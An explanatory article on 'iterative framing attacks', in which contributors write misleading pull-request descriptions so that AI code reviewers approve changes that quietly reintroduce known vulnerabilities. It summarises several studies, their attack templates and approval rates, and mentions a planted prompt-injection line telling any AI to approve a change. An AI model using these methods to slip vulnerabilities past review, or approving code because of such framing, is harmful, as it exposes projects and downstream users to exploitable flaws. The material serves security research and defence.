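# Iterative framing attacks on AI code reviewers

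## How AI code review works and what an outside contributor controls

AI code reviewers are language-model systems that read a proposed change to a program and recommend approving or rejecting it. They also read the author's description of what the change does and why, so an author who gives a false description can lead them to recommend code with a security hole. If the author can see the reviewer's objections, they can rewrite the description to answer them and try again. In an iterative framing attack, the author repeats this process without changing the dangerous code until the reviewer recommends approval.

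Attacks on AI code reviewers are a problem in software supply-chain security, the protection of programs that many other programs depend on. A vulnerability in a widely used open-source package affects everyone who builds on it, and open-source projects routinely receive proposed changes from strangers. Contributors have already deceived human reviewers, in the XZ Utils backdoor and with the University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" to the Linux kernel. An attacker can often run a copy of an AI reviewer and practise on it in private, which isn't possible with a human reviewer.

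### From submission to merge

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that also holds past versions. To change the code, a contributor edits a separate branch or copy, saves the edits as commits, each with a short message, and opens a pull request (PR). GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, defines a PR in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. The PR page shows the title, the description, the commits, the results of automated tests and the diff, which is the set of lines that the change adds, removes or alters.

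The diff contains the code the project will run if it accepts the change. The PR metadata is the title, description and commit messages the author writes to accompany it. The main study of these attacks also counts code comments as metadata. Comments are part of the diff, but they don't affect how the program runs, so for a reviewer they serve the same purpose as a description.

An outsider can submit all this without any special status in the project. Under the "fork and pull" model, anyone with read access to a repository can copy it if the owner allows copying, change the copy, and propose those changes for the original repository. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes this model as popular with open-source projects.

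*Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the review set-up of Strapi, an open-source content-management system with about 71,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. When a contributor opens a PR or marks a draft as ready, GitHub Actions, which runs a project's scripts automatically, starts a temporary machine. The machine fetches the repository and launches Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, with a prompt in which Strapi's developers ask for a review of code quality and security, including how the code handles user input and decides who may do what. Claude Code examines the change and posts its findings as comments on the PR. The contributor can reply, push more commits or edit the description. A maintainer, who has the right to change the main code, then merges or closes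 the PR. If the project requires a certain number of approvals or passing tests, GitHub shows on the PR what is still missing.

GitHub can hold back automatic workflows on an outside contributor's PR until someone approves the run, so a human may have to act before the review starts. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the reason is that these workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. The approval protects the project's credentials and is not a review of the code.

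### Assistants, agents and hosted tools

Early research tools for automated review estimated the quality of a change and drafted comments on it. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) traces the development from these tools to systems built on large language models, which also detect vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. These newer systems differ most in how much of the decision they leave to a person.

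An interactive assistant, such as GitHub Copilot's chat, helps a human decide whether to merge a change. The human asks whether the change is safe, reads the answer and can ask follow-up questions. An autonomous review agent runs automatically on each PR and posts a verdict. It applies the same configured instructions to every contributor, so attacks on it are much easier to rehearse.

Some projects build their agent from a general-purpose coding tool, as strapi does with Claude Code in a GitHub Action. Such an agent can search the project's files, inspect its version history in git and look things up on the web. The project writes the instructions and decides which tools the agent may use. Other projects install a hosted product. CodeRabbit, the most popular code-review app on GitHub according to Alexopoulos and colleagues, starts work when a contributor creates a PR. It combines several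 AI models with static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, and can also test a change in its own temporary sandbox. Customers can configure CodeRabbit through a web interface and a file in the repository, but they cannot see how it works internally.

Hosted tools also gather a lot of prose. CodeRabbit looks at the titles and descriptions of past PRs, and at issue tickets (bug reports or requests) linked to the current one, to work out the reason for a change. This should improve reviews for honest contributors. But outsiders can usually write both tickets and descriptions on a public project, so the person who submitted the change may also have written some of the extra context.

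Anthropic also sells a hosted reviewer, separate from Claude Code in a GitHub Action. Several specialised agents examine the change against the rest of the code and attach comments graded by severity. According to Anthropic, these findings neither approve nor block a PR. The main study's "Claude Code" experiments used the Action with each project's own prompt, so they provide little evidence about the hosted service.

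Alexopoulos and colleagues class Copilot as an interactive assistant, but its code-review product can now run automatically and draws on the whole repository. By default, GitHub also lets people request a Copilot review with a licence that the project's owner did not provide, so an outsider may be able to request one. Since 1 September 2026, each review has included an assessment of whether the PR is ready for approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A project can also let Copilot's approval count towards the number it requires. That option is off by default, and a new commit cancels an approval already given.

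Review instructions are often stored as files in the repository, so anyone can read them if the project is open source. These files include the workflow that launches Claude Code, CodeRabbit's configuration file, and the guidance files that Anthropic's and GitHub's reviewers use. An outsider can therefore copy the repository, run the same prompt on the same model, and learn the likely verdict before submitting anything. Less of a hosted tool's setup is visible, but its posted reviews still show what it flags.

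### Framing and the two versions of the main study

Reviewers have good reason to read metadata. When a diff deletes a safety check, they cannot tell from the diff alone whether the author made a mistake or removed a duplicate, and a sentence of explanation can direct them to the right part of the code. But the explanation does not change whether the code contains a vulnerability, so a security verdict should rest on the code.

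In psychology, the framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how something is presented, while the thing judged stays the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most people preferred the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but preferred the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. In a pull request, the diff is the thing judged and the metadata is its presentation. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a test of review agents against deceptive PRs, found the same effect in agents that rejected a malicious diff under one framing but approved the identical change under another.

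Confirmation bias, unlike framing, means seeking or interpreting evidence so that it supports a belief one already holds. The first version of the main study, from March 2026, used this concept to argue that a description calling the code safe creates an expectation, and that the model then interprets the code to fit it. The later version uses the term framing instead. The design of the experiments may explain the change. They hold the code fixed, vary the words around it and compare the verdicts, which is the definition of a framing test. Showing confirmation bias would also require evidence that the model had formed a belief and then weighed the code selectively in its favour, which a changed verdict alone cannot establish.

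The two versions also report different experiments, so their figures are easy to mix up. The March 2026 version reports tests of GitHub Copilot on 34 constructed PRs and Claude Code on 17. An attack counted as a success if the reviewer approved the misleading PR or gave an unclear recommendation, but rejected the change once the researchers removed the misleading text or told the reviewer to ignore it. By that measure, 12 of the 34 attacks on Copilot (35%) and 15 of the 17 on Claude Code (88%) succeeded.

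The later text, *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, is the ICSE version, named after the International Conference on Software Engineering. It cites popularity figures for review tools as of June 2026, so the revision dates from then or later. On 23 October 2026, co-author Diomidis Spinellis announced that the paper would appear at ICSE 2027 and gave its title as *When AI Agrees Too Much: Manipulating Automated Code Review via Bias Injection* (Spinellis, 2026). This version tests attacks on Claude Code and CodeRabbit using 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects, and its headline result is 32 approvals out of 33 (97%).

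### The outsider's attack

Both versions assume an attacker with no special access. The attacker searches a project's public history for a commit that fixed a security flaw and looks up the flaw in the CVE catalogue, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The attacker then produces a diff that undoes the fix, which is called vulnerability reintroduction. Git's revert command can do this, and if later edits conflict with the reversal, a coding agent can reconstruct it. Finally, the attacker writes metadata that presents the reversal as harmless, or as something the project needs, and submits the PR.

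In one of the strapi cases, the PR's description contradicted what its code did. The original flaw, CVE-2024-56143, let users bypass limits on which data they could see, and the fix added code to validate a parameter in their queries. The attacking PR removed that validation, which had kept the parameter from revealing forbidden data. Its description offered what looked like a mathematical proof that the parameter could never reveal such data.

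The outsider controls the diff and all the metadata. In the March version, Alexopoulos and colleagues add that misleading cues could also be hidden in branch names or function names. The outsider cannot rewrite the project's history or merge the change. The immediate goal is to get a recommendation to approve, and the damage depends on how much weight the project gives that recommendation.

Researchers study old flaws, even though a real attacker might invent a new one, partly because reviving an old flaw is a realistic attack. The attacker can automate the work and reuse an existing exploit. Old flaws also make it easier to establish whether the reviewer missed a real problem, because the fix and the public record show what was wrong. The March version also mentions that it is difficult to write new vulnerabilities with demonstrable impact.

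Known flaws should also favour the defender, because the evidence against the PR is in the repository, where a reviewer with access to the history can find it. Claude Code did this in one of the strapi tests, identifying the security fix that the PR reversed. Alexopoulos and colleagues infer that a reviewer that fails under these conditions would probably fail against a wider range of attacks. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, and reversals give the attacker an advantage over new bugs. Projects often undo earlier commits for ordinary reasons, so a request to reverse one is believable.

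The ground truth is also imperfect, because undoing a fix does not guarantee that the flaw returns. The project may have added other protections since. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that they are measuring differences between verdicts on the same change. That reply works for a claim about bias, but less well for a claim that an approval let a usable vulnerability through. For comparison, they use a baseline PR, which carries the same vulnerable change with neutral text. Claude Code approved one reversal even in that form, in a case where the flaw affected only a configuration that the project did not recommend, so its approval of that reversal is poor evidence of a framing effect.

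### Why this is not prompt injection

Prompt injection is the better-known way to subvert a language model through the text it reads. The attacker plants instructions in material the model should treat as data, for example by writing in a code comment that any AI system must approve the change. The attack works if the model treats the planted text as a command from its operator.

Alexopoulos and colleagues use the term "contextual-bias injection" for the use of PR metadata to sway a security verdict. The attacker makes false claims about the code but gives the model no commands. A filter that searches for instructions addressed to the model will therefore find none, and a model that reliably ignores planted instructions can still be misled. A project cannot simply forbid such claims, because honest contributors make the same kinds of claims in their PR metadata.

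The reviewer therefore has to check the contributor's claims, and some are much harder to check than others. According to *SEVRA-BENCH*, review agents more easily reject a claim that the submitted diff contradicts. When a claim rests on outside evidence or on assumptions about the rest of the repository, the agent must look beyond the diff to verify it or take the contributor's word for it.

One PR can contain both kinds of attack. When Copilot reviews a PR, it reads the project's custom instructions from the contributor's branch rather than from the main code, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A contributor who edits those files is writing instructions for the reviewer, so the edit counts as prompt injection even if the PR description contains only argument.

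Attackers can also respond to a reviewer by changing the code. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* examines contributors who use the reviewer's repair suggestions to produce revisions that seem to solve the reported problem but remain exploitable. Each of those attempts gives the reviewer a new diff, whereas a framing attack can resubmit the rejected vulnerable lines unchanged, with a different explanation.

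## Controlled experiments that tell a model the code is safe

Before attacking any review tool, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a simpler experiment to measure how much merely claiming that code is safe changes a model's verdict. They gave language models source files with one sentence of framing, varied only that sentence, and counted how often each model reported a vulnerability. The models had no pull request to read or repository to search.

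### Files, framings and models

*CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) collected vulnerable source files in more than 40 programming languages, paired each with its patched version and linked it to a CVE entry. Alexopoulos and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the fix changed a single file of manageable length. That cut 13,738 pairs to 3,968, from which they drew 250 at random across five groups. Two groups contain cross-site scripting flaws, in PHP and JavaScript, which let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. One contains SQL injection flaws in PHP, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other two contain C programs that read or write memory outside the area set aside for them. Three of the vulnerable files contained only a "not found" message, which left 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones.

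Each of six models reviewed 497 files once under each of five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. In the neutral framing, the user asked for a review for potential vulnerabilities. In the weak bug-free framing, the user believed that the code was secure. In the strong one, the user stated that someone had already reviewed the code and found it free of a named type of vulnerability, and asked the model to confirm this. In the two bug-present framings, the user either suspected that something might be wrong or stated that the file contained the named flaw. The model had to answer yes or no, point to a line and explain its answer.

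### Detection falls, and so do false alarms

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 matter most here because the review pipelines in the later attack tests run on them. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files under neutral framing and 75.5% under strong bug-free framing. For Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%.

The largest drops occurred in older models. GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files (97.2%) under neutral framing but only nine (3.6%) when told that the code was clean. Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate fell from 68.4% to 8.5%, and DeepSeek V3's from 96.8% to 53.8%. These drops are now mostly of historical interest, but newer models were not always more resistant. Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model, lost 16 points, fewer than Sonnet 4.5. Under the weak framing, which expressed only a belief that the code was secure, Haiku fell to 14.6% and GPT-4o-mini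 to 74.1%, while Gemini and DeepSeek hardly changed.

Under neutral framing, every model except Haiku also flagged at least 88% of the patched files, and Haiku flagged 68.4% of them, the same rate at which it flagged vulnerable ones. This makes it less clear that the models could find the vulnerabilities before they were told the code was safe, as the numbers above suggest. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published results, is the share of vulnerable files flagged minus the share of patched files flagged.

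| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → strong bug-free | Patched files flagged, neutral → strong bug-free | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | about 88% → 71% | 7.7 → 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | about 96% → 55% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
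| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |

A model that flagged files at random would score a difference of zero, whatever proportion it flagged. Under neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini did hardly better. It had very little ability to tell the two kinds of file apart, so the claim of safety could not reduce that ability by much. The claim instead changed how often the model flagged files, from nearly always to nearly never.

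The files partly explain the low scores. The median file is 707 lines long and the median patch changes five of them, so the vulnerable and patched versions are almost identical. Any other suspicious-looking code in the file will trigger an alarm in both.

### A moved threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the two things that the detection rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. If H is the share of vulnerable files flagged, F the share of patched files flagged, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

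sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative criterion (c) means that the observer says yes readily. If the evidence for both kinds of file follows normal curves of equal spread, the published rates give Opus 4.5 a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 under neutral framing and 0.7 under strong bug-free framing, while its criterion moves from −1.4 to −0.9. Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and its criterion from −1.8 to −0.4. GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity stays near zero (0.1, then 0.3), while its criterion moves from −1.9 to +1.9. With some 250 files of each kind, the changes in sensitivity could be sampling error, but the shifts in criterion are too large for that.

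This also explains why the differences in the table grow under a framing meant to mislead. When a model flags nearly everything, both rates are close to 100%, so the gap between them must be small. A stricter criterion lowers the rates and leaves room for a larger gap. So the rise from 1.7 to 20.6 points doesn't mean that a false assurance made Sonnet 4.5 a much better judge of code.

Haiku became less likely to raise an alarm when told that there might be a security issue. Its detection rate fell from 68.4% to 43.7%, and the rate at which it flagged patched files fell by almost the same amount, to 43.2%. This confirms that the framing moved Haiku's threshold for raising an alarm, though in the opposite direction from the one expected.

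In the March version, Alexopoulos and colleagues argue that the effect is lopsided because bug-free framing lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection by 93.5 points, while bug-present framing raised its false alarms by only 0.8 points, a ratio of 114 to one. Most of that ratio is due to a ceiling, since the model was already flagging 96.8% of the patched files and could rise by only 3.2 points. They also compare the 231 vulnerabilities it lost under bug-free framing with the 29 it gained under bug-present framing. But it had missed only seven vulnerable files under neutral framing, so the 29 must count files where it newly named the right flaw. On that measure, bug-free framing caused a net loss of 69 files, which is still more than 29 but a much smaller imbalance.

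Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for a moving threshold in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.2, on 435 vulnerable C and C++ code samples and 435 benign counterparts, varying what they told the models about the author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, they plotted the change in false alarms against the change in detections. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994, so when a cue raised or lowered detections by one point, false alarms moved in the same direction by almost exactly one point. Precision, the share of alarms that fell on vulnerable code, stayed near one half, the level expected by chance when half the samples are vulnerable.

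In their results, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73.1% of the vulnerable samples and 63.5% of the benign ones with no cue. After a sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code correctly, it flagged 53.5% and 48.6%. Both rates fell, as in the CrossVul table, but here the gap between them narrowed from about ten points to five instead of widening.

They also found that the lopsidedness depends on wording. Stressing the benefit of passing safe code lowered detection by 25 points on average, while stressing the cost of a missed vulnerability did not change it. When they changed the stated task instead, asking the model to look for violations of coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, and asking it to verify compliance lowered detection by less than four.

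### What the alarms were about

A yes-or-no score gives a model credit for flagging a vulnerable file even if it identifies the wrong flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the models' explanations with the patches. Under neutral framing, between 46% and 71% of detections were for a flaw other than the one the patch fixed, so the detection rates above 95% overstate how often the models found the known vulnerability.

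Multiplying each detection rate by its share of correct explanations gives an estimate of how often a model flagged a vulnerable file for the right reason. For Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is about 41% of files under neutral framing and 44% under strong bug-free framing. For Opus 4.5, it is 52% and 55%. Neither model lost correct findings on balance, because the flags that disappeared were mostly mistaken. In the March version, DeepSeek fell from 33% to 29% and Gemini from 41% to 37%. Each drop is about nine files out of 247, which is small enough to be chance. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku, which had the steepest drops in detection, did lose correct findings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 31% to 3%, and Haiku from 20% to 5%.

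The wording of the strong framing may partly explain this. The neutral prompt asked about any kind of vulnerability, while the strong bug-free prompt asked the model to confirm that one named type was absent. A model that suspected a different flaw could reasonably report that the named type was absent. That would remove reports of the wrong flaw and keep the correct ones, as seen in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the weak framing named no type and still cut Haiku's detection by 54 points.

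The lost alarms still matter to an attacker. A reviewer that rejects a vulnerable change for a mistaken reason still blocks it, and a framing that removes that reason lets the change through.

Files labeled "patched" can also have flaws other than the known one that was removed. The researchers examined 240 alarms on patched files and found that 25% concerned real, unrelated bugs. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If the sample was divided evenly among the six models, the share for the other five was under a fifth. The table therefore overstates Opus 4.5's false-alarm rate, and the model tells good code from bad better than a difference of 7.7 points suggests.

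Many of the remaining alarms were simple errors. In an earlier review of 160 alarms from the four older models, some alarms about memory flaws were for a risky function made safe by a check that the model had missed. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, flagged one patched file because it did not recognise the project's own bounds-checking macro. In nearly a third of the alarms about injection flaws, the model assumed that every variable held user input.

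Models often reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons, even when nobody tries to mislead them. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on vulnerable and patched versions of the same code and found that 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts, or 30.3%, rested on wrong reasoning. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions. Shahriar and colleagues found the same problem when they added a cue. Mentioning an eminent author changed GPT 5.2's verdict from safe to vulnerable on nine vulnerable samples, but the model named the actual flaw in only two.

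Later models can separate vulnerable from benign code much better than the CrossVul table suggests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 detected 91.0% of vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 36.1% of benign ones, a difference of about 55 points. The paper used a different benchmark of only 150 samples and did not test framing, so it doesn't show how a claim that the code is safe affects a more capable model, whose performance has further to fall.

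### Differences by weakness type

The March version breaks down the results for the four older models by type of flaw. Under strong bug-free framing, the share of alarms that named the right flaw rose by an average of 28 points for cross-site scripting in JavaScript, 14 for the same flaw in PHP and 12 for SQL injection. The paper calls this measure a true positive rate, but it must be the share of alarms that were correct, because the number of flaws correctly found fell in all four models. The average changes it reports for the memory flaws, 3.5 and 9.7 points, are averages of absolute values. One model went up and the other went down, and the changes nearly cancel. Each average covers only two or three models, because GPT-4o-mini raised too few alarms under this framing to be included, and Haiku raised too few on most types of flaw. This is weak evidence for the claim that injection and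 memory flaws respond differently.

Under strong bug-free framing, all four older models missed the same 34 files. Gemini, the most resistant of them, missed 51 files, and the other three also missed two thirds of those. Of the 34 files, 23 had memory flaws (ten out-of-bounds reads and 13 out-of-bounds writes) and 11 had injection flaws (five cross-site scripting and six SQL injection), even though the sample contained more injection files than memory files. About 23% of the memory files were missed by all four models, compared with 7% of the injection files.

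The fixes in these 34 cases are small. Some change a comparison from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", or add a check for a null pointer or a zero. Others concern context: whether to treat SVG images, which can carry scripts, as harmless, or whether to trust a header that names the type of web request. None of the flaws is simply a lack of protection. Checks like these also look unnecessary, so a contributor can plausibly describe removing them as cleanup. The researchers later tested GitHub Copilot on the same 34 cases, so it faced a set chosen for difficulty.

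A flaw's conspicuousness may matter more than its category. Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common weakness types in their data into those a reader can recognise on the surface, such as memory released twice, and those that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero. Claims about the author changed detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following state and under nine for recognisable ones. For claims about an earlier scan, the changes were 17 and ten points. The framing that praised recognising safe code changed detection by about 25 points for both kinds. Shahriar and colleagues count out-of-bounds writes among the recognisable flaws, yet these are the largest group in the 34 missed cases. The two results are compatible if the missing check in those files was subtle, as the small fixes suggest.

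Newer reviewers show a similar divide between injection and memory flaws. *SEVRA-BENCH* measured how often agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the underlying flaw as their reason. They scored above 80% on SQL injection and code injection, but 30% and 20% on use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released. These scores combine many misleading descriptions and include no neutral comparison, so they show which flaws the agents have trouble identifying, but not how much of that trouble comes from framing.

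### From a prompt to a pull request

In the CrossVul experiment, the claim of safety is in the request itself, which the person running the review would normally write and an outside contributor doesn't control. This matters because some deference to the request is reasonable. If a trusted colleague reports that someone has already checked the code, a flaw is less likely, and a rational reviewer should require more evidence before raising an alarm.

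The CrossVul experiment cannot separate sensible trust in the requester from undue influence, because it has no benchmark for how much a model should defer. *Represented but misread* (2026) used such a benchmark to examine how language models classify texts when told how common each class is. These statements mainly shifted the models' criterion, the threshold for choosing one class over another, as signal detection theory predicts. Models trained only to predict text shifted by 6% to 51% of the benchmark for using the stated rate. After further training, two of the models shifted by more than the benchmark, and rephrasing the statement halved the shift in one of them.

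In a real attack, the claim that the code is safe would come from the person with the most to gain from it, so a reviewer has reason to discount it. But the attacker can write far more than one sentence and tailor the argument to the code. The size of the effect in the prompt experiment therefore predicts little about its size in a pull request.

The models also judged whole files, whereas a reviewer of a pull request sees which lines the change removes. A deleted check stands out far more there than as a five-line difference in a 700-line file. A threshold measured on one task also may not carry over to another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studied when language models decide to act, found that a model's criterion on the paper's main test did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks.

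Finally, the models may have been trained on these files. The collection, *Cross-Language Vulnerability Dataset with File Changes and Commit Messages* (2021), has been publicly available since May 2021, and the projects and CVE entries behind it are public too. Memorisation alone would not explain why a verdict changes with the framing, because each file appears under all five framings. It could make a model harder to sway on a flaw it has memorised, in which case the experiment would understate the effect on unfamiliar code. The neutral results suggest that the models made little use of any such memory, since a model that had memorised which version of a file was vulnerable would not have flagged both.

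## Single attempts with a fixed misleading description

In the simplest version of the attack, an outside contributor submits one misleading description and never revises it. Published success rates for such attacks range from almost zero to well over half. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the ICSE version of the main study, found that fixed descriptions gained the attacker almost nothing against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The earlier March version reported a 35% success rate against GitHub Copilot.

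### The Copilot result

For the Copilot test, Alexopoulos and colleagues built a synthetic PR around each of the 34 CrossVul files that all four older models had missed, with text that presented the vulnerable change as a security improvement. They then asked Copilot's chat, using a GPT-4 option, to review each PR. Copilot rejected 22, approved six and gave mixed advice on the other six. The 12 it did not reject make up the reported 35%. When the researchers asked Copilot to judge the change without relying on the author's text, it rejected all 12.

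These hard cases were about a seventh of the 247 vulnerable files in the CrossVul experiment. If Copilot had resisted the attack on all the other 213 files, the attack would have succeeded on about 5% of the full set. The success rate for ordinary vulnerable changes is probably between 5% and 35%. The selection may matter less than it seems, because a flaw that models missed in a whole file can be easier to spot in a diff.

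The 35% also counts mixed advice as a success for the attacker. In the ICSE version, a review is "unclear" if it raises concerns of low or medium severity and recommends proceeding with caution, and only an outright approval counts as a success. By that stricter rule, the rate against Copilot was six in 34, or 18%. The stricter rule suits an interactive assistant better because a mixed review gives the reader a reason to look at the code again, though an attacker would still prefer a mixed review to a rejection.

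The researchers also did not submit the same 34 PRs with a neutral description as a control, so some of the 12 might have got through without any deception. The second query is a poor substitute for that control, because asking a model to disregard the author's account hints that the account is unreliable, which could itself make the model stricter. All 34 PRs were vulnerable, so the test cannot show whether the second query would also have made Copilot reject sound ones.

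Even without these problems, 34 cases would give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 52% for 12 successes in 34 cases, and about 8% to 34% for six. These intervals account for chance but not for how the cases were chosen. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how Copilot would do today.

### Templates from a study of code judges

The ICSE version tested two autonomous review agents in place of Copilot and gave every case a baseline PR. Its fixed descriptions came from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, in which Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied language models as judges of whether a program solves a given problem. In each of five languages, they collected one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 programming-contest problems and removed all the comments. They then made superficial changes that didn't affect the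 program's behaviour, such as adding a comment or renaming variables, and measured how six models' verdicts changed.

A short comment declaring the code correct made the judges more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct C++ programs rose from 65.2% to 81.8%, and its acceptance of incorrect ones rose from 20.7% to 36.5%. Both rates went up by about 16 points, the same kind of threshold shift that appeared when models were told that a file was secure.

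The other comments were less useful to an attacker. Comments implying that an expert wrote the code had little effect. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, they changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong programs by less than two points. Comments that described the wrong task made the judges harsher, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 22 to 27 points in those four languages.

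Alexopoulos and colleagues turned three of the six biases into templates for PR metadata: authority, self-declared correctness and misleading descriptions. They left out two that require changes to the code, and a third, in which the author claims to be a novice, because it increased rejections. Misleading comments had increased rejections far more, but the template adapted from them has a different purpose. It makes a harmful change look useful, whereas the comments in Moon and colleagues' experiment made a correct program look like the answer to some other question.

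The researchers tried all eight combinations of the three templates, including the one with no templates, on 33 known vulnerabilities, 17 in projects that use Claude Code and 16 in projects that use CodeRabbit. Of the 264 tests, 231 included at least one misleading claim.

Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 baseline PRs, whose text only named the changed files, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a bug in its review process. When the researchers emulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three PRs in each of five reruns. The templates reversed only one of the 29 baseline rejections. CodeRabbit approved a PR to the project fleet with text declaring the change correct, then rejected the same PR in all five reruns.

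The templates may even have made approval less likely. When the researchers resubmitted the 29 rejected baseline PRs ten times each, the reviewers approved 18 of the 290 submissions (6%), all in four of the 29 cases. If the templates had no effect, the seven templated versions of each PR should have drawn about a dozen approvals by chance, spread over three or four cases, but the reviewers approved only one case. Four borderline cases are too few to prove that the templates reduced approvals, but they show no sign that the templates helped.

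In one other case, a template clearly did backfire. Claude Code's only baseline approval was a change to the Python software kit for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. It also approved most of the templated versions, but rejected the one with the misleading template. Unlike the plain description, that template claimed the PR added protection against a particular network attack, and Claude Code pointed out that the code removed that protection.

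### How the reviewers caught the templates

Contradictions like this were one of three things that exposed the templates. The agents compared a PR's stated purpose with what its code did, and reported the mismatch when a supposed security improvement deleted a security check. In one review of the machine-learning project mlflow, the agent wrote that the changes made the code less secure, the opposite of what the PR claimed.

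In some reviews, the agents also treated the persuasion as a warning sign. Reviewing a PR to the database tool whodb, Claude Code said that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". In another case, an agent warned that software supply-chain attackers disguise malicious code as routine refactoring. Project documents also helped. The agent cited a file of rules for handling database queries in the whodb repository when it rejected a change that broke them.

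The judges in Moon and colleagues' study could do little of this. They saw a problem and a program, without an earlier version of the code, a project history or a security policy. They had no reason to suspect the author of a contest program, whereas strapi's prompt, for example, includes an instruction to look for vulnerabilities. The judges were also older models. Any of these differences could explain why a claim of correctness swayed the judges but not the review agents, and the template test does not distinguish between them.

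It is also unclear how far the template test disagrees with the Copilot test. Counting only approvals, the attacker succeeded in six of 34 cases against Copilot and one of 29 against the two agents, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because Copilot ran on an older model or faced cases chosen for difficulty. The Copilot test also had no baseline, so Copilot might have approved some of the six cases regardless of the description.

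Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that the templates' weakness was their generic claims, and designed their next attack around arguments specific to each change.

### Fifteen framings of the same change

*SEVRA-BENCH*, published in June 2026, tests descriptions that are each written for a particular flaw, rather than taken from a template, but never change in response to a review. The benchmark contains 1,062 malicious PRs based on 150 past security fixes, covering ten of the most common types of weakness. To make each PR, the researchers applied a fix in reverse and had Claude Opus 4.6 write the title, description and commit message from the CVE record and one of 15 framings.

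Some framings pass the change off as ordinary work, such as a bug fix, a refactoring or a speed improvement. Others cite an outside authority, an earlier approval or the needs of another package. A few point to passing tests, hide the change in a long list of unrelated edits, or appeal to sympathy for customers affected by an outage.

Eight models served as review agents. Each could read the diff, browse and search the repository, look through past commits and merge the PR. Their instructions were to review the code, with no mention of security, because the benchmark is meant to test whether agents notice vulnerabilities unprompted. This makes the test harder for the reviewer than one with a prompt like strapi's. Each review used a new agent with no memory of earlier PRs.

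The quantity of interest is the probability that an agent approves a given diff *d* under a given framing *φ*:

P(approve | *d*, *φ*)

If framing had no influence, this probability would be the same for every *φ* as long as *d* stayed fixed. The benchmark summarises the outcomes with two measures:

refusal rate = malicious PRs not approved ÷ all valid reviews

security reason rate = PRs blocked mainly for a security reason ÷ all PRs blocked

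A review that times out without approving the PR counts as a refusal, so not every refusal is a deliberate rejection. An agent that refused everything would score 100%, so the benchmark includes genuine security fixes to measure wrongful rejections.

A separate language model decides whether a stated reason concerns security, and it can be too strict. Agents often described a memory flaw accurately as a programming error, such as a read past the end of a buffer, without explaining how an attacker could exploit it. *SEVRA-BENCH* did not count these answers as security reasons, so the low scores on memory flaws overstate how often the agents failed to find them.

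| Model behind the review agent | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
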